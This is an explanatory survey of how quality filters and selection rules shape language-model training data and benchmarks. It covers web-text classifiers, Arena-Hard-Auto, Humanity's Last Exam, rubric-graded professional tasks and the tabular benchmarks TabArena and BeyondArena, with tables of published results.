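Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested whether a stricter filter leaves better text. The study used a similar classifier whose reference set was OpenWebText2, another collection of pages linked from Reddit. Gao varied the share of documents discarded from 41% to 93% but kept every training set at 40 gigabytes, so that stricter filtering didn't mean less data. Gao then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set and evaluated it on 13 tasks.

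Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. The best setting differed between tasks, and some tasks showed no clear trend. GPT-3's developers discarded about 98.7% of their web data, more than Gao did at any setting.

Gao suspected that the filter was discarding good text that didn't resemble OpenWebText2. To check, Gao trained a second classifier to distinguish books from OpenWebText and measured the share of book-like documents in each filtered set. If the first filter had been selecting good writing of all kinds, that share should have grown, because junk pages look nothing like books. The share stayed fairly steady until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. Beyond those points, the filter kept a smaller fraction of book-like and medical text than of documents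 overall.

Performance on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of passages from novels, also fell, but only at stricter filter settings than those at which book-like text declined. Gao attributes the fall in performance to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The order of the two declines is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

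### How much of the benefit comes from the mix of domains

A quality filter changes how much of the training text comes from each domain, and it also selects particular pages within each domain. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *Organize the Web*. They defined 24 topics, such as health and politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. A large language model labelled a sample of web pages, and smaller models trained on those labels then labelled a collection of 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

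FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext are two widely used quality filters. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated pages for educational value, and a smaller model learned to predict the ratings. DCLM-fasttext selects text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. In one study, both filters increased the shares of science and technology, health, history and politics, to varying degrees. DCLM-fasttext kept much more text about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu did, and more comment sections and creative writing.

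Wettig and colleagues measured the share of each topic and format in each filter's output, then drew random pages from the unfiltered collection to match those shares. The resulting sample has the filter's mix of topics and formats but not its choice of individual pages. The table shows results for models with a billion parameters. MMLU, one of the nine tasks in the average, is a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects.

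| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 30.3 | 51.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 34.3 | 54.2 |
| Random pages with FineWeb-Edu's mix | 33.2 | 53.8 |
| DCLM-fasttext | 33.4 | 55.1 |
| Random pages with DCLM-fasttext's mix | 32.0 | 52.8 |

The domain mix alone reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain and 73% of its MMLU gain, compared with 35% and 56% for DCLM-fasttext. FineWeb-Edu's advantage on these tasks thus came largely from favoring certain domains, while most of DCLM-fasttext's average gain came from choosing particular pages within domains.

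The percentages are less precise than they look. FineWeb-Edu's average gain was 2.6 points, so an error of half a point would move the 84% by almost 20 percentage points. The models were also weak at MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%.

### Removing bad text

Nait Saada and colleagues tested the common belief that these filters work by selecting text that resembles the reference set. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective samples of web text, using several reference sets. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

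If the belief were right, the models should also have become better at predicting the reference set. With most reference sets, they improved only up to a point as filtering became stricter, then got worse. Under strict filtering, some did worse than a model trained on all the web text.

The researchers then divided one reference set into tenths by the classifier's scores. As filtering became stricter, models kept improving on the top-scoring tenths but got much worse on the lowest. This happened because a page scores highly if it is common in the reference set and rare on the web, so the filter can give low scores to parts of the reference set that look like ordinary web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the main value of filtering is removing bad text at scale.

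"Bad" still depends on what the classifier has learned. One reference set, OpenOrca, consists of instructions with answers written by language models. Its documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to give short documents higher scores. This continued even after the researchers removed the shorter documents from the OpenOrca sample, and stopped only when they matched the lengths in the web sample. Gururangan and colleagues' filter gave longer articles higher scores instead. Shortness and length can't both be signs of quality, so at least one of the classifiers was responding to an incidental feature of its training data.

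Another experiment compared the filter's scores with a kind of quality that the researchers controlled by shuffling the words in documents. Models trained on less shuffled collections generally did better than others, even at predicting text from more shuffled ones. By contrast, training on pages the filter scored higher did not consistently help models predict lower-scoring pages. The researchers therefore recommend seeing this kind of filtering only as a way to align training data with the tests that models will later take.

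### How benchmarks influence what counts as good text

Developers often choose a filter by training models on differently filtered text and keeping the filter that gives the best benchmark scores. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, note that the developers of the DCLM filter found its reference set this way. More recently, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses average rank across benchmarks as its final measure of a filter. A benchmark's mix of subjects can therefore affect which training text developers regard as good.

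Different benchmarks favor different text. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on varying mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for MMLU and for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. The predicted mixture for MMLU had much more science and technology, followed by history and health, and more academic writing. The one for HellaSwag had more text about hobbies and fashion, and many more tutorials. FineWeb-Edu raised MMLU scores by 4 points but lowered HellaSwag scores by 1.5, so a developer who checked only one of the two benchmarks would have adopted or rejected it depending on which one they chose.

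Mizrahi and colleagues explicitly used benchmarks to choose training text. They measured how similar 10 million web documents were to questions from the training sets of chosen benchmarks, trained a classifier to recognize the closest matches, and kept the top-scoring 10% of the full collection. They also removed text that overlapped with the test questions. The table shows how models with 7 billion parameters scored when the filter targeted one benchmark or ten.

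| Target of the filter | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 50.8 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 61.5 |
| Ten benchmarks, including both | 48.9 | 59.9 |

In a longer training run, the model whose filter targeted all ten benchmarks averaged 66.5 on them, while a model trained on DCLM-filtered text averaged 64.8. On 39 other benchmarks, the targeted model scored lower, with 44.2 against 46.3 for the DCLM model. So even ten benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense and language were too narrow a target.

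Targeting the 39 benchmarks instead gave a score of 65.0 on the original ten, slightly above the DCLM filter's, even though those ten were not used to select the text. In a separate experiment, results on the ten barely changed as the number of targeted benchmarks grew from one to five, then improved as the researchers added more. It is therefore safer to select training text using a broad set of benchmarks than a few popular ones.

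Filters can also favor text written in the style of a test. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 web documents and scored everything with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and GSM8K in its top 5%. Its reference set includes posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so it may favor a short question followed by a direct answer. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions highly. The researchers' own classifier, trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not noticeably favor them.

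This preference can worsen contamination. If a test question has leaked onto the web and the filter keeps only the top 5% of documents, including the one containing the question, the question becomes about 20 times as common in the training text.

These experiments show that benchmarks influence which training text developers keep, and that this choice in turn affects benchmark scores. This is a reason for caution when a model leads on MMLU, because its developers may have selected training text on the subjects that MMLU covers. A filter that discards most poetry may also look like an improvement if none of the benchmarks used to choose it includes poetry. The experiments don't show that the filters change which items enter later benchmarks, although developers can also apply quality scores directly to test prompts.

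### The case for filtering

Even so, filtering often makes models better. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used a quality classifier to remove different amounts of text from C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on what remained. They compared these models' results on question-answering datasets, grouped by domain, with those of a model trained on all of C4.

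| Training text kept | Average | Academic | Biomedical | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the lowest-scoring 9% | +2.5% | +6.4% | +6.1% | −2.2% |
| All but the lowest-scoring 54% | +0.7% | +0.8% | +1.7% | −6.7% |
| All but the highest-scoring 27% | −3.1% | −2.7% | −2.2% | +2.1% |

Light filtering improved average results even though it left less text to learn from. Removing the highest-scoring text made them worse, so the classifier's score contained useful information. Stricter filtering helped less, much as Gao had found. Results for books, unlike the average, fell under ordinary filtering and rose when the researchers removed the highest-scoring text.

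The academic and biomedical results also show that the quality scores a filter gives a domain's documents don't necessarily predict how well models will do in that domain. Academic and biomedical documents in the Pile, a collection drawn from many kinds of sources, received low scores, yet light filtering improved performance most on questions in these areas. Longpre and colleagues measured the scores on the Pile but the gains on C4, so one possible explanation is that C4 had few specialist documents for the filter to remove.

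Wettig and colleagues found that quality filters raise benchmark scores even when the mix of domains is held fixed. They built three training sets with the same topic and format targets, tuned for MMLU and HellaSwag. Choosing pages at random within each domain gave an average score of 54.6 across the nine tasks, compared with 56.2 when FineWeb-Edu chose them and 56.1 when DCLM-fasttext did. Developers can therefore set the domain shares themselves and still gain about 1.5 points by using a filter within each domain.

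Most of this evidence comes from question-answering and similar benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence about other uses of a model. Godey and colleagues trained models on French and English web text filtered for general quality, then used a language model to judge how well those models continued ordinary passages. Their models tended to beat others of similar size at this task but did worse than most of them on standard benchmarks. They caution that some of their technical training choices may have contributed to the low benchmark scores. They also included text from FineWeb-Edu in the training data, so the result can't be credited to their own filter alone.

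## Selecting test questions by quality, difficulty and checkable answers

The classifiers in the previous section score training text, and benchmark builders apply similar rules to test questions. They may keep a question because a language model rated it highly, because current models get it wrong, or because software can check the answer. In this section, "domains" means subjects and kinds of work.

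### A quality score for chatbot prompts

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, but collecting enough of them takes time and money. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a program called BenchBuilder to select a small set of prompts that would predict the ranking cheaply. They used it to make Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts on which a language model judges the answers. Testing a model on it costs about $20.

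BenchBuilder works as follows:

1. Take 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and remove duplicates, conversations of more than one turn, and anything not in English.
2. Group prompts with similar meanings into 4,000 topic clusters.
3. Ask GPT-4-Turbo which of seven qualities each prompt has. The number of qualities is the prompt's score.
4. Discard prompts that score below 6 and clusters that average below 5.
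5. Choose 250 of the remaining clusters (just over 500) at random and take two prompts from each.

To see how common the qualities are, Li and colleagues had an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, label 75,000 Arena prompts.

| Quality | What the prompt must do | Share of Arena prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world application | Relate to a practical use | 87.9% |
| Domain knowledge | Test knowledge of a particular field | 63.4% |
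| Specificity | Ask for a well-defined output | 57.3% |
| Technical accuracy | Need a correct and precise technical answer | 39.0% |
| Complexity | Have several parts or levels | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | Require working out a solution step by step | 34.9% |
| Creativity | Call for a creative approach | 26.1% |

The cut-off of 6 makes this list favour technical requests, because a prompt can lack only one quality. A request for a poem or a wedding speech usually needs neither technical accuracy nor problem-solving, so it can score at most 5, however hard it is to do well. A mathematics question can lack creativity and still pass. One example in the paper, which asks for the final speed of an accelerating aeroplane and the force on it, scores 6 because it has every quality except creativity.

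The rule about cluster averages then removes whole topics, including any demanding prompts in them. Game development and mathematical proofs were among the topics that scored high. Image processing with OpenCV, a programming library, averaged 5.5, and physics problems averaged 5.0, just enough to be kept. Questions about US presidents averaged 3.2 and greetings 2.7, and a cluster on flirting by text message also scored low. Li and colleagues describe the result as "mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving queries" and list a possible skew towards technical domains as a limitation of their method.

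GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts matched the majority vote of three other language models 85.6% of the time. This is evidence that models apply the criteria in similar ways, but it doesn't show that people would judge prompt quality the same way.

Taking two prompts from each cluster keeps a few popular topics from filling the benchmark. But about seven in eight clusters have already been removed by then, and sampling from the rest can't restore them. Equal numbers per cluster also don't guarantee equal numbers per subject. If the software split programming into 300 clusters and medicine into 10, programming would get about 30 times as many prompts.

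### What the filter gains

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard-Auto to tell models apart. They measure separability as the percentage of model pairs whose scores have non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Of the 190 pairs among their 20 models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4%, while MT-Bench, an older benchmark, separated 22.6%. MT-Bench has only 160 prompts, which probably accounts for part of the difference. AlpacaEval, with 800 prompts, separated 83.2%.

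Comparisons with random prompts from the same pool are more informative about the filter itself. Li and colleagues made this comparison for both Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows the correlation between each benchmark's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical.

| Prompts | Separability | Rank correlation |
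|---|---|---|
| 500 selected from Chatbot Arena | 80.5% | 94.7% |
| 500 random, first sample | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| 500 random, second sample | 76.3% | 72.5% |
| 250 selected from WildChat | 86.7% | 91.5% |
| 250 random from WildChat | 75.6% | 45.5% |

(Arena-Hard-Auto's separability is lower here than the 87.4% above because the judge compared each pair of answers once instead of twice.)

The filter improved separability by 4 to 11 points and agreement with the Arena ranking by much more. A random sample has roughly the users' mix of topics, yet it predicted their ranking poorly, plausibly because answers to prompts like "hi" give the judge little basis for comparing two models. These results are a strong argument for using filtered prompts to forecast the Arena ranking at low cost.

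Arena-Hard-Auto's rank correlation with human preferences is 98.6% in the paper's abstract but 93.2% in its main results table. The two figures are measured against different rankings.

| Chatbot Arena ranking used for comparison | Adjusted for answer style | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | No | 93.2% |
| Harder English prompts | No | 96.7% |
| Harder English prompts | Yes, in both rankings | 98.6% |

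The adjustment for style removes the estimated effect of an answer's length and formatting on the judgements. The 93.2% is therefore the figure to use for ordinary English prompts. Agreement rises when the Arena ranking comes from prompts more like the ones the filter selects, as one would expect. (The paper also reports 98.6% for a measure of how often two rankings confidently agree about a pair of models, which is easy to confuse with the correlation.)

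Even a high correlation allows some large errors. For $n$ models whose positions in the two rankings differ by $d_i$, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If two rankings of 20 models differed only in that the first- and seventh-place models were swapped, the sum of squared rank differences would be 72 and the rank correlation would still be 94.6%.

A more serious problem is that an overall ranking gives little information about any one domain. Models that are good at coding tend to be good at other things, so a benchmark of coding prompts alone might reproduce most of the overall order. Suppose that one of the 20 models writes terrible poetry and that poetry accounts for 2% of the Arena's votes. The model's overall rank would barely change, and a benchmark without any poetry could match the Arena almost perfectly. To find out whether a benchmark represents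 creative writing, its builders would have to compare it with a ranking based on votes about creative writing.

Version 2.0 of the benchmark addressed this gap by adding a separate group of creative-writing prompts. It has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code. Creative writing therefore makes up a third of the new set. Having a separate group ensures that creative writing is included regardless of how poems score on quality.

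### Questions that models get wrong

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) selects questions mainly by difficulty. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, created it because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* how they chose the questions, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes later changes.

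Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. When someone entered a question, the organisers' system tested it on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements, and experts and organisers decided in a second round which ones to accept. After corrections, the public set has 2,500 questions. The organisers also keep a private set to check whether models have overfitted to the public one.

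One correction added another selection rule, which removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. A person checked for this when a model answered a question correctly with a search tool but failed without one. The rule probably removes a larger share of questions about obscure facts than of calculations, because the answers to calculations can't be looked up.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the final questions, according to the encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Biology and medicine make up 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%. The humanities and social sciences together make up 9%, and the rest are miscellaneous. A model that improves by 10 points in mathematics therefore gains 4.1 points overall, while the same improvement in the humanities and social sciences adds 0.9.

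The emphasis on mathematics is partly deliberate. Phan and colleagues wanted difficult mathematical problems because they test reasoning that is useful in many fields. We therefore can't tell from the subject shares how much the difficulty rule contributed. That would require an acceptance rate for each subject, calculated from the subject shares of the 70,000 attempts and of the 13,000 that passed. The version published in the journal *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes the exam as having "broad subject coverage". It does cover dozens of subjects, but the questions are far from evenly spread over them.

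### How filtering against models distorts a test

Adversarial filtering removes questions that chosen models already answer correctly. This keeps a benchmark from being too easy at release, but it also makes the choice of questions depend on those models' weaknesses.

Removing the questions that a model answers correctly shifts a benchmark toward the subjects that model is worse at. Suppose a pool is half history and half mathematics, and the filtering model answers 90% of the history questions and 60% of the mathematics questions correctly. The filter keeps 10% of the history and 40% of the mathematics, so mathematics makes up 80% of the benchmark. A filtering model with the opposite strengths would produce a benchmark that was 80% history.

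Adversarial filtering can also make comparisons between models unfair. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of a pool correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If the builders keep only the questions A got wrong, A scores 0% on the benchmark and B still scores 60%. The gap would be smaller in practice because real models share many of their mistakes, and HLE's organisers used several models to filter. Still, later models may score higher than the filtering models partly because of the selection.

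Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low initial scores were partly by design. The filtering models didn't score exactly zero, because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another try. They kept such questions instead of filtering again, and they warn that small differences between scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The filter also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Such a question looks very difficult because a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and that the models never gave those answers. All of them would pass, while only 18.6% of attempts passed overall. Faulty questions would then make up 3/18.6, or 16%, of what reached the reviewers. The 3% is invented, but the fivefold increase follows from HLE's actual pass rate. Expert reviewers have to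 catch these mistakes in questions that are hard for them too.

Phan and colleagues estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the final answers, and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. Even a perfect model might therefore score well below 100%, although a disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, since the second expert may have made the mistake. Removing every disputed question would make the scores more accurate without much effect on the mix of subjects. The combined share of biology, medicine and chemistry would fall only from about 18% of the questions to 17.4%.

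The organisers have since produced two cleaner versions. HLE-Rolling receives regular corrections, and its update of September 17, 2026 also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis includes HLE-Diamond in its current index and lists the original exam among its legacy evaluations, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its documentation of the tests it runs.

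Scores have risen quickly. The best score on the full set in the early 2025 paper was 8%. The highest on Scale Labs' leaderboard is now 54.8%, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. These figures come from different question sets and test conditions, so they don't form a single ranking, but they do show that many of the questions that were too hard for models in early 2025 no longer are. Swapping in harder questions, as HLE-Rolling does, repeats the selection with newer models, which may be weak in different subjects.

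*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reverses the difficulty rule by favoring questions that people find easy, so that a leading model's failure is surprising. One of its 544 prompts shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and four closely related prompts. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception, so a builder who kept only the prompts that models failed would end up mostly with a test of vision. HLE also looks for weaknesses in models, but its difficulty rule left a test in which only about 14% of questions need a picture or diagram.

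### Selecting questions that separate models

A question that every model answers equally well does not help rank them, so benchmark builders have a reason to prefer questions on which scores vary. The Brazilian benchmark *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of which subjects that preference would favour. The researchers collected 395 open-ended questions from the entrance exams of two universities, divided them into 919 parts, and tested 21 models on 880 of these parts. A language model checked each answer against a list of points it should contain, and the score, from 0 to 10, reflects the fraction of points it found.

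Santos and colleagues had people label each question with the skills it requires. They didn't use separation between models to choose the questions, so their results help show what such a rule would select. The standard deviation in the table measures how widely the models' scores vary.

| Skill | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 7.52 | 1.92 |
| Image understanding | 7.79 | 1.45 |
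| Prior knowledge | 8.04 | 1.40 |
| Text understanding | 8.14 | 1.22 |

Mathematical reasoning separated the models most. If a pool had equal numbers of questions on mathematical reasoning and text understanding, and each question's chance of selection were proportional to the standard deviation for its skill, mathematics would make up 61% of the benchmark. A strict cut-off might shift the mix further.

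Some of the extra variation in scores may come from how the exam is graded rather than from differences in ability. Santos and colleagues explain that one slip in algebra can make all the later steps wrong, while an essay with a mistake may still make most of the required points.

The conclusion also depends on which models are included. In the full results by subject, on a scale from 0 to 100, it differs between the best models and the whole group.

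| Models compared | Scores in mathematics | Scores in Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30.1 to 86.7 | 45.4 to 92.9 |
| Top five overall | 82.6 to 86.7 | 85.3 to 92.9 |

Across all 21 models, scores varied more in mathematics than in Portuguese, largely because a few small models did very badly at mathematics. Among the top five models, scores varied more in Portuguese, so a builder who wanted to rank those five would do better to add questions about Portuguese language and literature. The subject favoured by choosing questions that separate models therefore depends on which models the builders test.

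This choice could affect how models rank, even near the top. GPT-5-mini beat Qwen3.5-122B by 0.9 points overall but trailed it by 1.0 in mathematics. The best overall score was 9.10 out of 10, and Santos and colleagues suggest adding a harder, adversarial subset in future. Mathematics has the lowest average score of the nine subjects and philosophy the highest, so a subset of the questions on which models score lowest would probably contain more mathematics and less philosophy.

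### Answers that software can check

Exact scoring requires answers that software can check, either by comparing them with a stored solution or by running them. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short, exact answer. A language model compares each final answer with the official one, so a correct answer can count even if its wording differs slightly.

Mathematics and programming suit this format because long, difficult work in these fields can end in something short or testable. Several pages of calculation may lead to one number, and a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Equally hard work in history usually ends in an argument, and two good historians may reach different conclusions. The same is true of a lawyer advising a client or a teacher planning a course. A benchmark builder could ask each of them a question with one short answer, but it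 would leave out most of what makes their work difficult.

HLE's instructions for reviewers explicitly exclude questions about ethics and questions that ask the model to explain why something is so, by assigning them a score of 0. The exam can still include history and philosophy questions with definite answers, such as who wrote a text or what an inscription means. The humanities and social sciences make up 9% of the questions, but this figure overstates how well the exam represents those fields, because it counts only questions that fit the format.

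When benchmark builders apply several filters in a row, moderate preferences for one subject multiply. If a mathematics question is twice as likely as a philosophy question to pass each of three filters, for quality, difficulty and checkable answers, it is eight times as likely to pass all three, assuming each ratio holds among the questions that passed the earlier filters. A pool with equal numbers of both would then produce a benchmark that is 89% mathematics.

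Some narrowing is reasonable because exact scoring takes few resources and a model can't improve its result by writing more. Judges of open-ended answers are easier to sway. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 44.5 to 53.5. Adjusting for style removed this advantage, but only for the features of style they measured. Scale Labs, an organiser of HLE, says a high score on it would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions but would not alone suggest that a model can do research by itself.

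### Grading open-ended work with rubrics

A rubric lists specific things that a good answer should contain. It lets graders assess long, open-ended tasks through a series of small judgements. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, used rubrics in *Xpertbench*, a test of professional work. They asked experts to submit tasks from their own jobs, not exam questions. One finance task asks for a comparison of two defence companies' orders, profits and cash flow for a credit-rating committee.

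Most tasks have between 15 and 40 checkpoints, each of which must be clearly true or false of an answer. Experts give each checkpoint a weight from 1 to 10. If $x_i$ is 1 when the answer meets checkpoint $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A report that meets checkpoints with weights of 10 and 6 but misses one with a weight of 4 scores 16/20, or 80%. Two quite different reports can both score well, which isn't possible when the official answer is a single number.

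The 1,346 tasks cover a much wider range of work than HLE. Education supplies 24% of them, engineering and applied sciences 20%, finance 18%, law 16%, and the humanities and social sciences 9%. Computer science (7%) and healthcare (6%) have the smallest shares. The researchers chose these seven fields for their economic contribution, intellectual complexity and social impact, so the mix may not match professional work in general.

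The selection rules still exclude many tasks. The researchers kept tasks that current models found difficult, that were typical of a profession, and that had clear criteria for success. They dropped any that depended on subjective preference. A request for a lesson plan can stay if experts agree on what the plan must include. A request for a moving eulogy is harder to keep, because a speech can meet every criterion without moving the mourners. Rubrics therefore extend testing to professional judgement where experts can agree on the requirements in advance, but not to work whose quality depends mainly on taste.

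Rubrics also make scoring less certain. In BLUEX v2, two people gave the same verdict on 94.5% of rubric points, while the automatic judge's verdicts matched theirs on 89.5% and 87.0%. The tasks in *Xpertbench* are longer, and its judge needs an example that an expert has already graded for each task. Preparing those examples took so much work that the researchers tested models on only 245 of the 1,346 tasks. Computer science and healthcare had too few tasks in this subset for separate results, so *Xpertbench* reports them for only five of its seven domains.

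| Domain | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 73.25% | 84.65% |
| Law | 65.54% | 64.79% |
| Education | 57.96% | 59.29% |
| Engineering and applied sciences | 49.58% | 42.84% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 83.02% | 80.58% |
| All 245 tasks | 66.20% | 64.78% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first overall by 1.4 points, although GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher in finance. If the five reported domains counted equally, GPT-5.4 would lead by 66.4% to 65.9%. The 1.4-point and 0.5-point gaps are small for a test of 245 tasks, and the overall scores include the computer science and healthcare tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better. Someone choosing a model for financial analysis would learn more from the finance scores than from either average.

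## Admission rules for whole datasets: the case of tabular data

The filters in the previous section apply to one question at a time. In some benchmarks each item is a whole dataset, so a single decision can add or remove thousands of rows from one field. Tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) is a good case because one research team published strict admission rules in June 2025 and a partly overlapping team loosened them a year later. In this section, "domains" means both kinds of data, such as very large or time-ordered tables, and fields of application, such as finance or medicine.

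### Why the benchmarks are collections of tables

In tabular prediction, a model learns from rows where the answer is known and then predicts one column, the target, for new rows. A bank's table might have a row for each borrower, columns for income and past debts, and a target column showing who failed to repay.

Every table has its own columns and target, and a method that predicts loan defaults well may predict the strength of concrete poorly. Researchers therefore test each method on many tables and combine the results.

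Three families of models compete on tabular data. Gradient-boosted decision trees, such as CatBoost and LightGBM, build a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Neural networks such as RealMLP and TabM train from scratch on each table. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, have already been trained on a very large number of other tables, many of them synthetic. They take the rows of a new table whose answers are known as input and predict the missing answers without further training.

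### Random, temporal and grouped splits

To test a model, researchers hide the answers for some rows. *Beyond IID*, the paper that introduced the looser rules, distinguishes three ways to choose those rows:

- A random split picks them by chance. Researchers call tasks that suit this split IID, for "independent and identically distributed".
- A temporal split trains on earlier rows and tests on later ones.
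- A grouped split keeps all rows from one source, such as a patient or a hospital, on the same side, so the model is tested on sources it has never seen.

*Beyond IID* (2026) illustrates that the right split depends on the use as well as the table. In its example, two people have the same table of card transactions. One wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up. A random split suits this purpose because the unchecked transactions come from the same period as the checked ones, and a temporal split would make the model look worse than it is. The other wants to block new frauds as they happen and needs a temporal split. A random split would let that model learn from transactions made after the ones it is tested on, which would make its score too high.

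The wrong split can also change the ranking of models. For two grouped datasets, the researchers compared the rankings from random and grouped splits using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The values were only 0.49 and 0.60.

### TabArena's ten rules

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,053 differently named datasets from 13 earlier benchmarking studies. Two of the researchers reviewed them by hand and kept 51, or 4.8%. Their ten selection rules fall into four groups.

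| Concern | Rules |
|---|---|
| Errors | No duplicates; no leaks or other irreversible damage from earlier processing |
| Scope | Suited to a random split; 500 to 250,000 training rows; no artificial data |
| Judgement | Published for prediction in a real application; tabular methods are a sensible choice; no obvious ethical concerns |
| Practicality | A licence that allows research use; automatic download from a public repository |

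The rules about errors are the easiest to defend. A leak is information in the table that reveals the answer, so a model can score well without being useful. Duplicates distort the mix of data. One earlier collection contributed 180 artificial datasets, 17% of the pool, that were variations on two families of formulas. Removing them made the pool more balanced.

The rule about real applications takes more judgement to apply. The curators' checklist requires one sentence on who would benefit from better predictions. A table of truck component failures passed because better predictions would reduce manual checks and prevent accidents. A 1973 survey of the occupations of fathers and sons failed because it was designed to test a hypothesis about families. This distinction is sensible for a prediction benchmark, but it probably excludes more social science data than banking data, since banks often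 collect data to make predictions.

Erickson and colleagues recorded only the first reason they noticed for rejecting each dataset, so most of their counts depend on the order in which they checked the rules. The effect of the random-split rule is clearer. Of the 119 datasets that passed every other rule, it excluded the 68 (57%) that needed a temporal or grouped split.

The rule addressed a real error, since earlier benchmarks had used random splits on data unsuited to them. The curators could have corrected the error by splitting such datasets properly, but they removed them instead and said so openly. They limited the first version to small and medium-sized tables with random splits, and left time-dependent, grouped, very small and very large data for later versions.

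### How earlier collections fare

Most datasets in earlier collections fail these rules.

| Earlier collection | Datasets | Datasets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| OpenML-CC18 | 72 | 9 |
| AutoML Benchmark | 104 | 15 |
| TALENT | 300 | 39 |
| TabRepo | 200 | 19 |
| TabReD | 8 | 0 |

The low pass rates are not just criticism of rivals, since two members of the TabArena team had built TabRepo themselves.

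TabReD's count of zero accepted datasets isn't directly comparable with OpenML-CC18's nine, because Rubachev and colleagues built TabReD to fill a gap in time-dependent data, which TabArena's scope excludes. At least four of TabReD's eight datasets later entered the benchmark with looser rules, including tables for predicting delivery times and the weather. The pass rates therefore count both out-of-scope and flawed datasets as failures, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a collection contains bad data.

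Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) report in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* that the 51 datasets span ten fields of application, with business and finance the most frequent. Of the 49 datasets that *Beyond IID* labels by field, 22 (45%) are in business, marketing and finance, and 5 (10%) are in medicine and healthcare.

### BeyondArena admits what TabArena left out

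BeyondArena, the benchmark introduced in *Beyond IID* in June 2026, keeps much of the earlier approach but accepts temporal and grouped tasks, each with a suitable split. It also accepts tables with as few as 100 training rows, cuts very large tables to about a million training rows, and includes free-text columns. The curators considered 1,128 datasets and admitted 142, or 12.6%. Of these, 103 use random splits, 21 temporal and 18 grouped.

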